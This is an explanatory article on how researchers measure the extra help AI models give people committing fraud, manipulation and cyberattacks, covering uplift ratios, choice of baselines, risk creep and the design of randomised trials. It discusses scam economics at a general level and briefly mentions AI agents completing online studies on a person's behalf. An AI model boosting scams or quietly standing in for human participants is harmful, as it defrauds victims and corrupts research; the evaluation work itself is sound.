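# Measuring how much AI helps people commit fraud, manipulation and cyber abuse

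## What uplift means and why speed, cost and scale matter

In AI testing, uplift is the change in what people achieve at a task when they have a given AI model, compared with a stated alternative such as a search engine. Researchers have measured uplift in harmless tasks such as programming and legal work, but in AI safety the word usually refers to how much more damage someone could do with the model than without it. Developers and government institutes try to measure this for large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the results inform decisions about releasing a model and protecting it against abuse.

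### A difference between two outcomes

Suppose people trying a certain scam succeed in 10% of attempts, and similar people trying it with an AI model succeed in 15%. The uplift is 5 percentage points as a difference, or 1.5 as a ratio. The difference gives the number of extra victims, 5 for every 100 people approached, while the ratio shows how large the improvement is relative to the success rate without AI.

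Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio: human performance with AI divided by human performance alone. It has no units, so evaluators can compare tasks that are scored differently. But it doesn't show the starting point. If the share of people approached who become victims rises from 0.01% to 0.015%, the ratio is 1.5, but there are only 5 more victims per 100,000 people approached. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that increases in risk should be given in absolute terms for this reason, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Ratios are also limited when people already do well alone, because someone who succeeds 80% of the time cannot improve by more than a factor of 1.25.

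Measuring uplift requires estimating what would have happened without the model, known as the counterfactual. Evaluators can't observe this directly, because the same person can't make the same first attempt both with and without help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, therefore has evaluators estimate the effect by comparing a group that has the model with one that doesn't. The groups have to be alike, because a model may teach a novice a great deal and an expert nothing. An uplift figure applies only to the kind of person, task and model tested, and to the alternative the model was compared with. People without the model usually still have search engines, accomplices or other AI models, and the result can change depending on which of these the comparison group uses.

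*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls "uplift" a misnomer because some studies find that access to AI brings no gain. Uplift can be zero, or negative if the model misleads its user. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, OpenAI has also used the term for changes in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison, so a company document that reports uplift may not be describing a study with human participants.

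Uplift is how much AI helps people do a task. Risk also depends on how often people try and how much damage follows. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, and absolute risk as the total amount. If a country would lose £100 million a year to some type of fraud without a new model and £104 million with it, the marginal risk is £4 million a year and the absolute risk is £104 million a year.

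Williams and colleagues say marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their total probability. For fraud, the reverse is partly true. Victims and banks report losses, so a rough total exists, but it is hard to work out how much of it AI caused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes the same difficulty with cyberattacks, where a rise in recorded attacks could reflect help from AI or better detection. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that relying on marginal figures can also leave a rise in absolute risk undetected when the baseline keeps shifting.

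### From what a model can do to the harm that follows

A test can measure capability, willingness, assisted performance or harm. In the case of a fake message from a bank, capability is whether a model can write a convincing one, and willingness is whether it will do so for a stranger who asks. Assisted performance is whether the stranger gets money out of anyone with the message. Harm is the losses across a whole country, which depend on how many people try. A result for one of these is weak evidence about the others.

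A model's capability can differ from its willingness to help because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters and monitoring. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, point out that a refusal of one request gives incomplete information about what the model could do. Someone using a copy with the safeguards removed may meet no refusal at all. A test that only counts refusals can also overstate the danger, because it would score a wrong answer to a criminal's question as dangerous if the model gave it readily. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, therefore separate compliance from accuracy.

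Neither quantity measures what a person achieves. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known ways of scoring the answers, usually involve no human user. Red-teaming involves people who try to get a model to produce forbidden output, but Vaccaro and colleagues observe that these exercises end as soon as the harmful content appears. A real user still has to recognise a good answer and act on it, and many will fail. Some will do better than the model could alone because they have things it lacks, such as knowledge of the victim or a bank account to receive the money.

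For this reason Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to test people alone, the model alone, and the two together. If the pair does no better than the model alone, the person may be doing little more than passing on its output. This is close to the normal case with agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. When someone types a single instruction, the agent does nearly all the work measured as "assisted performance".

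The last step, from performance to harm, depends on what criminals want. Lukošiūtė and Swanda use the example of phishing, in which criminals send messages that pose as a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. Language models write fluent messages, but the message is a small part of an operation that also needs infrastructure and expertise. They cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most susceptible people reply and the scammers waste no time on the rest. Better prose would not help a scammer who works this way and may even backfire. But the argument depends on the scammer's time being scarce. If a model handles the replies, talking to sceptics takes almost none of the scammer's time, so there is less reason to screen them out.

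### Fraud, manipulation and cyber abuse

Fraud is deception for gain. The victim hands over money, or something that leads to money, such as login details. In one common form, the romance scam, a false suitor builds trust over weeks and then asks for help with a bill. In another, the fraudster impersonates a chief executive to get an employee to make a payment. Fraud also includes identity theft, the use of someone else's personal data to obtain things in their name.

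Manipulation is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest argument and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. Researchers disagree about where the line between them falls. This matters for measurement because an experiment can show that a conversation changed someone's mind without showing whether the person was manipulated. For example, a chatbot also changes someone's mind when it uses accurate facts to talk them out of a conspiracy theory.

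Cyber abuse covers breaking into computer systems, stealing from them and disabling them. A familiar example is ransomware, malicious software that attackers use to lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. Intrusions pass through a sequence of stages called the attack chain. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use a standard seven-stage version, which begins with reconnaissance of the target and ends with the attacker achieving their goal. An attacker who fails at a necessary stage gets no further, so help with one stage may or may not change the outcome.

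Fraud, manipulation and cyber abuse overlap. A false invoice email manipulates an employee, may give the sender access to the company's network, and can end in a fraudulent transfer. The categories are still useful because success means something different in each, so evaluators have to count different things.

### Harms that already happen every day

Much of the discussion of uplift has centred on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where the main question is whether AI makes the act possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety policies, quotes one threshold that depends on whether a model would enable a non-expert "to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". In the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, the denominator is zero if a person could do nothing alone, so the uplift is infinite. They treat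 this as a sign of a new capability that calls for the highest level of scrutiny.

Fraud as a whole does not start from zero, because people already run romance scams and other frauds without language models. In the United Kingdom, romance fraud costs £106 million a year and identity fraud makes up 59% of reported fraud cases, according to figures that Mai and colleagues collect. A model can change how many people run scams, how many victims each scammer can handle, and how much each attempt costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February 2026 that AI had so far mainly sped up or scaled existing methods of cyberattack, and had not created new kinds.

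The difference from weapons is one of degree. AI may enable a beginner to break into a company's network for the first time, even though other people do it daily. Some cyberattacks also start from a rate of zero. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) give the example of unskilled amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant, which they assume does not happen at present. Guessing how many would try once they had AI is a different problem from estimating how much AI changes the rate of an existing crime.

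For everyday cases, the argument is that AI reduces the resources abuse requires. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind hold that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it will drastically reduce the money, time or rare skill needed for some stages of an attack. Those requirements have limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect criminals to adopt AI where it makes operations cheaper, lets them run in parallel or reduces the expertise needed, and where it helps, or at least does not hinder, getting past defences.

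The invented scammer shows why a success rate alone can miss all this.

| Situation (invented figures) | Attempts a month | Success rate | Successful scams a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Model improves each attempt | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| Model runs many attempts, less skilfully | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

In the bottom row, the model makes each attempt half as likely to work, but five times as many people lose money because there are far more attempts. An experiment that measured only the success rate per attempt would show negative uplift.

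Cost also affects who takes part. Suppose a successful scam brings in £60. At a 10% success rate, the average attempt earns £6, so if each attempt takes £8 worth of somebody's time, the scam loses money and few people will bother. If the cost falls to £1, the scam is profitable even at a 5% success rate, because the average attempt still earns £3. People who had better uses for their time now have a reason to start. Growth is still limited, because scammers run short of accounts to receive the money and filters begin to catch a pattern that repeats a thousand times. Saving time on writing leads to more crime only if writing was what held the operation back.

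### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues divide uplift into three forms. Efficacy uplift is the probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability without it. In the table, it is 1.5 in the second row and 0.5 in the third. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the number of attempts per year, which is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes. It is 10 for the single scammer in the third row. Volume uplift can rise because existing criminals make more attempts or because new criminals start, and these changes call for different responses.

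Target uplift is the ability to go after larger, more valuable or better defended victims. Murray and colleagues have no simple equation for it and look for indirect signs, such as growth in the number of attackers who take on large organisations. Target uplift can raise the damage even when the number of attempts and the success rate stay the same, as when a scammer moves from private individuals to company finance departments. It can also hide efficacy uplift, because an attacker who becomes more skilled and uses that skill to pursue harder victims may show no change in success rate.

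Rodriguez and colleagues instead distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. These categories do not match those of Murray and colleagues one to one. An amateur who gains the skill to attack a hospital has received capability uplift, but under Murray and colleagues' scheme the same case could count as efficacy, volume or target uplift, depending on what the person did before. Speed can also fall under more than one of their categories. It raises volume when attackers use the time saved to make more attempts, and it can raise the efficacy of a cyberattack when they exploit a newly published flaw within hours, while more systems are still unrepaired.

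Murray and colleagues designed their framework for cyberattacks. It applies easily to fraud, because a scam also either works or fails. It fits manipulation less well, because a persuasive message usually shifts a belief by some amount. Efficacy for manipulation therefore has to mean the average shift across many people, and a shift too small to notice in any one person can still matter if the message reaches millions.

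## Choosing what to compare the model with

Evaluators calculate uplift by subtracting a baseline result from the result people get with the model, so the answer depends on which baseline they choose. Suppose beginners with a new model complete a step of a fraud in 30% of attempts. The table compares that result with what similar beginners might achieve with other help.

| What the beginners have instead (invented figures) | Success rate | Uplift from the new model |
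|---|---|---|
| Only their own knowledge | 8% | 22 points |
| Internet search | 12% | 18 points |
| The best AI model of 2023 | 18% | 12 points |
| A freely downloadable model | 25% | 5 points |
| The developer's previous model | 27% | 3 points |
| A competitor's current model | 30% | 0 points |

Every row is accurate, so a developer could publish 22 points or zero without misreporting anything. Readers who didn't know which comparison was used couldn't interpret the number.

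Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies, distinguish between a control condition and a baseline. The control condition is the comparison group within one experiment, which researchers need to show that the model caused any difference in results. The baseline is the reference point people use to interpret that difference, across studies or over time. A company might want to know how far risk has risen since 2023, or whether its model adds anything to what rivals already sell, but it can't answer either question from a single trial that compares the model with a search engine.

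In interviews, researchers described controls that ranged from basic internet search to human experts. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so the measured effect of Copilot depends on which older tools the control group keeps. People in a control group with open internet access may also use AI against the rules, so the group may not be the AI-free comparison it is labelled as. The interviewees wanted researchers to say which technology the model replaces, to agree on standard control set-ups for common settings, and to choose both the control and the baseline to suit the decision the study is meant to inform.

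### A six-step framework from 2024

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out what a full case for added risk would have to contain. They were writing about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Once a developer has released the weights it can't recall them, and by default it can't see how people use them. The framework has six steps:

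1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk, meaning what open models add once the existing risk and defences are taken into account.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps with AI of their own.
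6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third step is especially important for fraud. Email filters can catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that writes better messages adds little risk if the filters still stop them. The fourth step allows more than one comparison. Anyone asking whether open release is worse than access through a company's own service has to check how well that company's safeguards work, rather than assume the closed model is safe.

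Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person) covered neither existing defences nor evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that none of the six studies was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk to society, not that the studies were wrong.

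They also worked through two cases themselves. For software that automatically searches for security flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in February 2024. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. For sexual images altered without the subject's consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open models could be customised to depict a specific person, needed little expertise and could run on a phone.

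The finding that the models of early 2024 added little to existing tools for exploiting security flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, given suitable tools and access, can discover new security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction along the way. Astra is a closed model, so this is not direct evidence about open ones. Even so, we can infer almost nothing about the models available now from the early 2024 finding.

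Even papers that use the phrase "marginal risk" can use different baselines. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) counts any threat that AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional attack methods. Kapoor and colleagues ask what open models add beyond closed models or older technology. If every closed model already offers some kind of help, an open model that offers the same help adds marginal risk under the first definition but perhaps not under the second.

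### Six candidate baselines

A comparison with people who have no AI shows how much AI as a whole has contributed. A bank asking how much of the growth in fraud to blame on AI would want this figure. But it doesn't show how much of the help a criminal could get elsewhere. The fiftieth capable chat assistant to reach the market would show a large uplift over no AI, even if its release changed nothing. Williams and colleagues also list a "human" baseline, which is easy to confuse with this one. It compares the model's own performance with a person's, so it measures capability rather than uplift.

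Internet search is the natural comparison when the obstacle is knowledge, because a model that only repeats what anyone can look up adds little beyond convenience. For fraud, though, the obstacle is often labour. A search engine can find advice on how to write to a victim, but it can't carry on five hundred conversations. Almost any competent chat model would therefore show a large uplift over search, which makes this comparison a poor way to tell models apart. Search engines also now put AI-written answers above their results, so a control group given "internet search" in 2026 has better help than one given it in 2021.

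Tying the baseline to a fixed date avoids that problem by specifying which tools count. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* quotes an OpenAI threshold for biological and chemical threats that measures assistance against the tools available in 2021. In a footnote on novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Such a baseline gives the same answer whichever company does the measuring, but it shows only how much has changed since the chosen year, not what caused the change. Banks may have tightened their checks since 2021 and criminals may have learned new methods, with no help from AI in either case. The baseline also gets harder to test over time, since few participants still work as people did then and old models are no longer sold.

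Developers can compare a new model with their own previous one, which they know best, and run the same tests on both. This shows what will change for users when the new model is released, which helps developers decide whether existing safeguards are still adequate. However, the comparison doesn't measure the risk the previous model already carried. If that model greatly helped fraudsters, a new model with zero uplift over it would help them just as much.

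Comparing the model with a competitor's tests whether releasing it gives criminals anything they couldn't already get from another company. The result depends on the competitor's safeguards as well as its model's abilities, and outsiders can see little of either. The result can also go out of date if the competitor strengthens its filters or withdraws the model.

Freely downloadable models are a firmer reference point. Anyone can test them and nobody can withdraw them, so a determined criminal can get at least as much help as they provide. Microsoft's February 2025 framework explicitly mentions this comparison. But the comparison hides the effort of getting a model running. A criminal who can type a request into a popular app may not be able to set up a large model on rented hardware, and an experiment that gives both groups a working system doesn't measure that difference.

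### What developers compare themselves with

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts these options into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI models, for example one with only the technology of 2023. The term "pre-AI" is a little loose, since people could already use capable chat models in 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

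A single policy can use both kinds of comparison. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic at that time used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before adding safeguards, but could reconsider which safeguards it required if a rival crossed the same capability threshold without equivalent protection.

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London non-profit, examined this practice of comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of these (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which Williams and colleagues quote, was the most detailed.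 It allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards after confirming that a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI had to judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this wording may change.

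To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as it seems, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching those safeguards would leave total risk roughly unchanged. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Rivals also keep some of their safeguards confidential, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to underestimate them.

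Even if the company gets all this right, misuse risk stays the same only if criminals also know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. If 1,000 would-be fraudsters use a popular assistant that refuses to help them, and 900 move to an equally good rival that doesn't refuse, the assistant's safeguards still stop the other 100, though this is a weak effect. Williams and colleagues think the condition about combining models is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths. A fraudster might use one model to write messages and another to imitate a voice.

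### Risk creep

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for many small increases in risk that add up while each stays below the level that would prompt action. In an invented example, a scam succeeds 10% of the time at first, and a developer must add safeguards if a release raises that rate by 5 percentage points or more.

| Release | Success rate | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the start |
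|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 16% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third | 19% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth | 22% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Fifth | 25% | 3 points | 15 points |

Each release adds 3 victims per 100 people, so none reaches the 5-point trigger when the baseline is the previous model. Yet after five releases, the scam works two and a half times as often as it did at the start. If the baseline had stayed fixed at the start, the second release would have reached the trigger. Ratios make the problem worse because the same 3 extra victims look less important with each release. The first release multiplies the success rate by 1.3, and the fifth by only 1.14.

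Five developers who each compare their model with the best one on the market would produce the same table as one company making five releases, and each could truthfully say that it had added only 3 points. This comparison also makes the trigger depend on how often developers release models. A developer that made the whole 15-point jump in one release would have to act, while one that made it over five releases would not.

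### Moving and fixed baselines

The argument for a moving baseline is that if criminals can get equal help elsewhere, withholding a model stops few crimes and deprives honest users of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in June 2025 were the same six companies, adds that a standard fixed in 2023 could put developers at a disadvantage to less careful rivals, and that developers may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international rules. Another reason to move the baseline is that the world's dangers also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

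Anthropic has moved towards this view. It had earlier committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

A fixed baseline gives a clear benchmark and reveals risk creep. It also stops the least careful company from setting the standard for the rest. Under a moving baseline, one reckless release makes every later model look less harmful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how this could happen even before a reckless release. If companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Williams and colleagues find it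 hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* calls the idea of marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a laboratory with poor security that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that other careless laboratories would not excuse this one. But the analogy fits accidents better than deliberate misuse. A second leaky laboratory nearly doubles the danger because it can leak by itself, while a scammer who already uses one model doesn't get twice as much help from having a second, equally helpful one. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a new model adds to the danger from existing models or merely replaces one of them as the criminal's tool.

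For fraud, a new model probably both replaces older ones and adds to the danger. It replaces an old model for scammers who would have switched anyway, and adds to the danger when it reaches people who wouldn't have, or when it works well in combination with other models. So the moving baseline suits a decision about one release, provided someone has checked how readily criminals switch. A government or a bank can't use it to judge whether the total danger has become too high.

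One solution is to publish both figures. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks for less than this. It wants developers to state which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Anthropic goes further in the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026. Its regular risk reports are to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is small. If the company thinks the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that affected the decision. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the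 report.

The policy covers only catastrophic risks, so it excludes everyday fraud, and it doesn't require uplift scores against two baselines. A trial could produce both scores with three groups: one without AI, one with the best model already available, and one with the new model. Based on the first table in this section, the new model's uplift would be 18 points over internet search, the baseline without AI, and zero over the best model already available.

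## Trials that give some people AI access and others none

A human uplift trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do something. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group that gets the model or a control group that doesn't, then compare how well the groups do. Medical researchers test drugs with the same design, the randomised controlled trial.

### An invented trial from start to finish

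Suppose a government wants to know whether a new chat model helps beginners commit invoice fraud, in which a criminal tricks a company into paying a false bill. The researchers start with a threat scenario, a description of who the criminal is and where a model might help. In this case, the criminal has no criminal experience, works alone and has little money. The researchers use the scenario to choose the task and the participants.

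Researchers can't let anyone defraud a real company, so they set up a mock one, whose staff have agreed to handle a mixture of genuine and false requests. Each participant has two weeks to get one false bill paid. An ethics board reviews the plan, and a small pilot shows whether the task is far too easy or far too hard. The main measure is whether the company pays, but the researchers also record how far each person gets. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points and observing how people use the model, because a single yes-or-no result reveals little about how AI changes their behaviour.

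Recruitment can take a lot of work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers studying weapons-related tasks invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable teams. The invented trial has 80 participants. A computer randomly assigns 40 of them to use the model plus internet search, and the other 40 to use internet search alone. All of them receive hourly pay and a bonus for success, since a real criminal would be motivated. The mock company's staff don't know who has the model. The researchers compare the groups using a method they published before collecting any data.

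The company pays 14 of the 40 people with the model (35%) and 8 of the 40 without it (20%), so the measured uplift is 15 percentage points.

### What random assignment secures

Random assignment removes any systematic link between participants' traits and their access to AI. If participants chose whether to use the model, those who did might be more motivated or better with computers, which could explain a higher success rate. Randomly assigned groups can still differ by luck, but researchers can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce. They can attribute a larger difference to being given the model.

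A difference in results between the groups doesn't prove that the model's answers caused it. Participants know whether they have the model, so those with it may try harder because they expect it to work, while those without it may give up early. Dropouts can also make the remaining groups unlike each other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore bases the main analysis on the groups people were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. Even with random assignment, the volunteers may not resemble fraudsters, and the mock company may not resemble a real one.

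### What a small trial can establish

With only 40 people per group, chance can strongly affect the measured difference. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary between repeats of the trial, is the square root of (0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 40) + (0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40), or about 0.098. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 15 points gives a 95% interval of about −4 to 34 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true uplift. The data are compatible with a model that slightly hinders beginners or one that raises their success rate from 20% to 54%.

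Because the interval includes zero, researchers would conventionally call the result "not statistically significant", which might be shortened in a summary to "no significant uplift". The result isn't evidence of no uplift, because the best estimate is still 15 points and the trial had low power, meaning it had little chance of detecting an effect of that size.

| People per group | 95% interval if success rates are 20% and 35% | Chance of detecting a true uplift of 15 points |
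|---|---|---|
| 40 | −4 to 34 points | about 33% |
| 140 | 5 to 25 points | about 80% |
| 400 | 9 to 21 points | over 99% |

Small trials can also exaggerate how much AI helps. With 40 people per group and 20% success in the control group, only a difference of at least 20 percentage points would be statistically significant. If the true uplift is 15 points, any trial of this size that finds a significant gain will overstate the uplift.

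To show that a model gives little help, researchers have to decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then rule out anything larger. If they choose 5 percentage points, and both groups succeed exactly 20% of the time, each group would need nearly 500 people for the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them to stay within 5 points of zero.

Two biology studies published in February 2026 illustrate how the measured effect of AI depends on the task as well as the sample. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 beginners eight weeks of laboratory work. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with internet access alone. The researchers had planned for 40.4% and 18.8%, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of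 the odds (roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12%). More of the AI group did complete 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used written and coding tasks and reported that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, since adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is nearer three and a half times. Both studies used models from around mid-2025. A fraud study that only graded written plans might likewise find a large gain without showing that anyone would lose money.

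### Nine problems that practitioners describe

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025. Seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities and only one at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about what developers do internally. The 16 studies the researchers discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split evenly between two groups, would detect the 15-point uplift in the invented example less than half the time.

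Paskov and colleagues sort the problems by the type of validity they threaten. A trial has construct validity if its task, comparison and measures match what the researchers want to study. It has internal validity if AI access caused the difference between the groups, and external validity if the result holds for other people, places and times.

| Problem | Validity threatened | Main remedies proposed |
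|---|---|---|
| The task covers only some of the ways to do harm | Construct | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Everyday tools in the control group contain AI | Construct | Agreed conventions for controls and baselines |
| The people of interest are hard to recruit | External | Natural experiments; AI agents as extra participants in pilots |
| Participants differ in skill with AI, and improve | Internal, external | Measuring skill, training, balancing the groups |
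| The model changes during the study | Construct, internal | Fixed model versions |
| AI or its advice reaches the control group | Internal | Monitoring, blocking, separating the groups |
| Participants' expectations affect the result | Internal, external | Hiding the groups from scorers; later statistical checks |
| Reports omit important details | External | Expert advisory boards; fuller reports for selected readers |
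| Readers apply results to other models or later dates | External | Shared tasks, stated baselines, fixed versions |

A natural experiment uses a difference in access that arose for reasons unrelated to the study. If a company releases a tool region by region because it is short of computing power, researchers can compare regions that have the tool with regions that don't have it yet. This method suits studies of office work better than studies of crime, because companies can see what their employees produce, while successful fraudsters hide what they do.

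Most of these problems also occur in other experiments with people. Paskov and colleagues rate only changes to the model as distinctive to language models. Several of the other problems are harder to deal with because AI is so widely available.

### Keeping AI out of the control group

Hong and colleagues supplied the control group with laptops that blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that some ordinary web pages now contain AI-written text, so neither method removes all AI influence.

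Blocking AI summaries in search results gives a cleaner comparison with a world without AI, but fewer and fewer people use the internet that way. Leaving them on shows what the model adds to search as it now exists, which is probably less than it adds to search without summaries. If a report says only "internet access", readers can't tell whether the researchers blocked the summaries.

Some people won't work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 57 software developers submitted their own tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to join the study. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks and people that AI probably helps most, and METR thinks its estimates probably understate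 the gain in speed. The invented fraud trial avoids part of this problem because participants don't choose the task, but it would still miss people who refuse to risk two weeks without a chatbot.

Control participants can also cheat by secretly using the model, which makes it look safer than it is. Suppose 8 of the 40 do this, and the model helps them as much as it helps the group given access. The control group's expected success rate rises from 20% to 23%, so the measured uplift falls from 15 points to 12.

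Removing the cheats from the analysis leaves 32 people who are no longer a fair match for the group with the model, because the cheats may have been the most determined members of the control group or the most stuck. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* keeps everyone in the main analysis and recommends a second estimate that allows for actual use. All of the model group used AI and so did 20% of the control group, a gap of 80 percentage points. Dividing the measured 12-point difference by 0.8 recovers the 15-point uplift. The correction works only if the researchers know how many people cheated, and if being assigned the model affected success only through using it.

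In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use. Hong and colleagues reached the same conclusions with those four left out, though others may have used AI without admitting it. Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out secret use either, but most of their participants on written tasks had little reason to cheat because they worked in person for hourly pay without bonuses. The risk of secret use is greater in online studies. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes participants who have AI improve or write their answers, and AI agents that can complete several studies at once on a person's behalf.

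Bonuses encourage volunteers to persist as a criminal might, but they also give the control group a reason to break the rules and use AI. Practitioners' suggestions for dealing with this include keeping the groups in different places, scheduling them at different times, and letting people admit after the study, without penalty, that they used AI.

### Models that change and users who improve

One interviewee who was working on a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and the researchers could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants at once, the trial measures the average effect of two versions, which may not match the effect of either. If it reaches only some of them, people in the same group receive different help. Longer trials are more likely to be affected by updates. During the eight-week laboratory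 trial, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and the participants got access to both.

Developers could keep a fixed version of a model available until a study ends, but independent researchers can't make them do so. Researchers should also say whether the model's safeguards were on. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, so their result applies to people who can get around those filters or don't face them.

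Participants' skill with AI also affects the result. The interviewee from an AI company expected that someone who had never used generative AI would gain little from it, but might succeed after six months of practice. A trial can therefore find little uplift because its participants don't know how to get help from the model.

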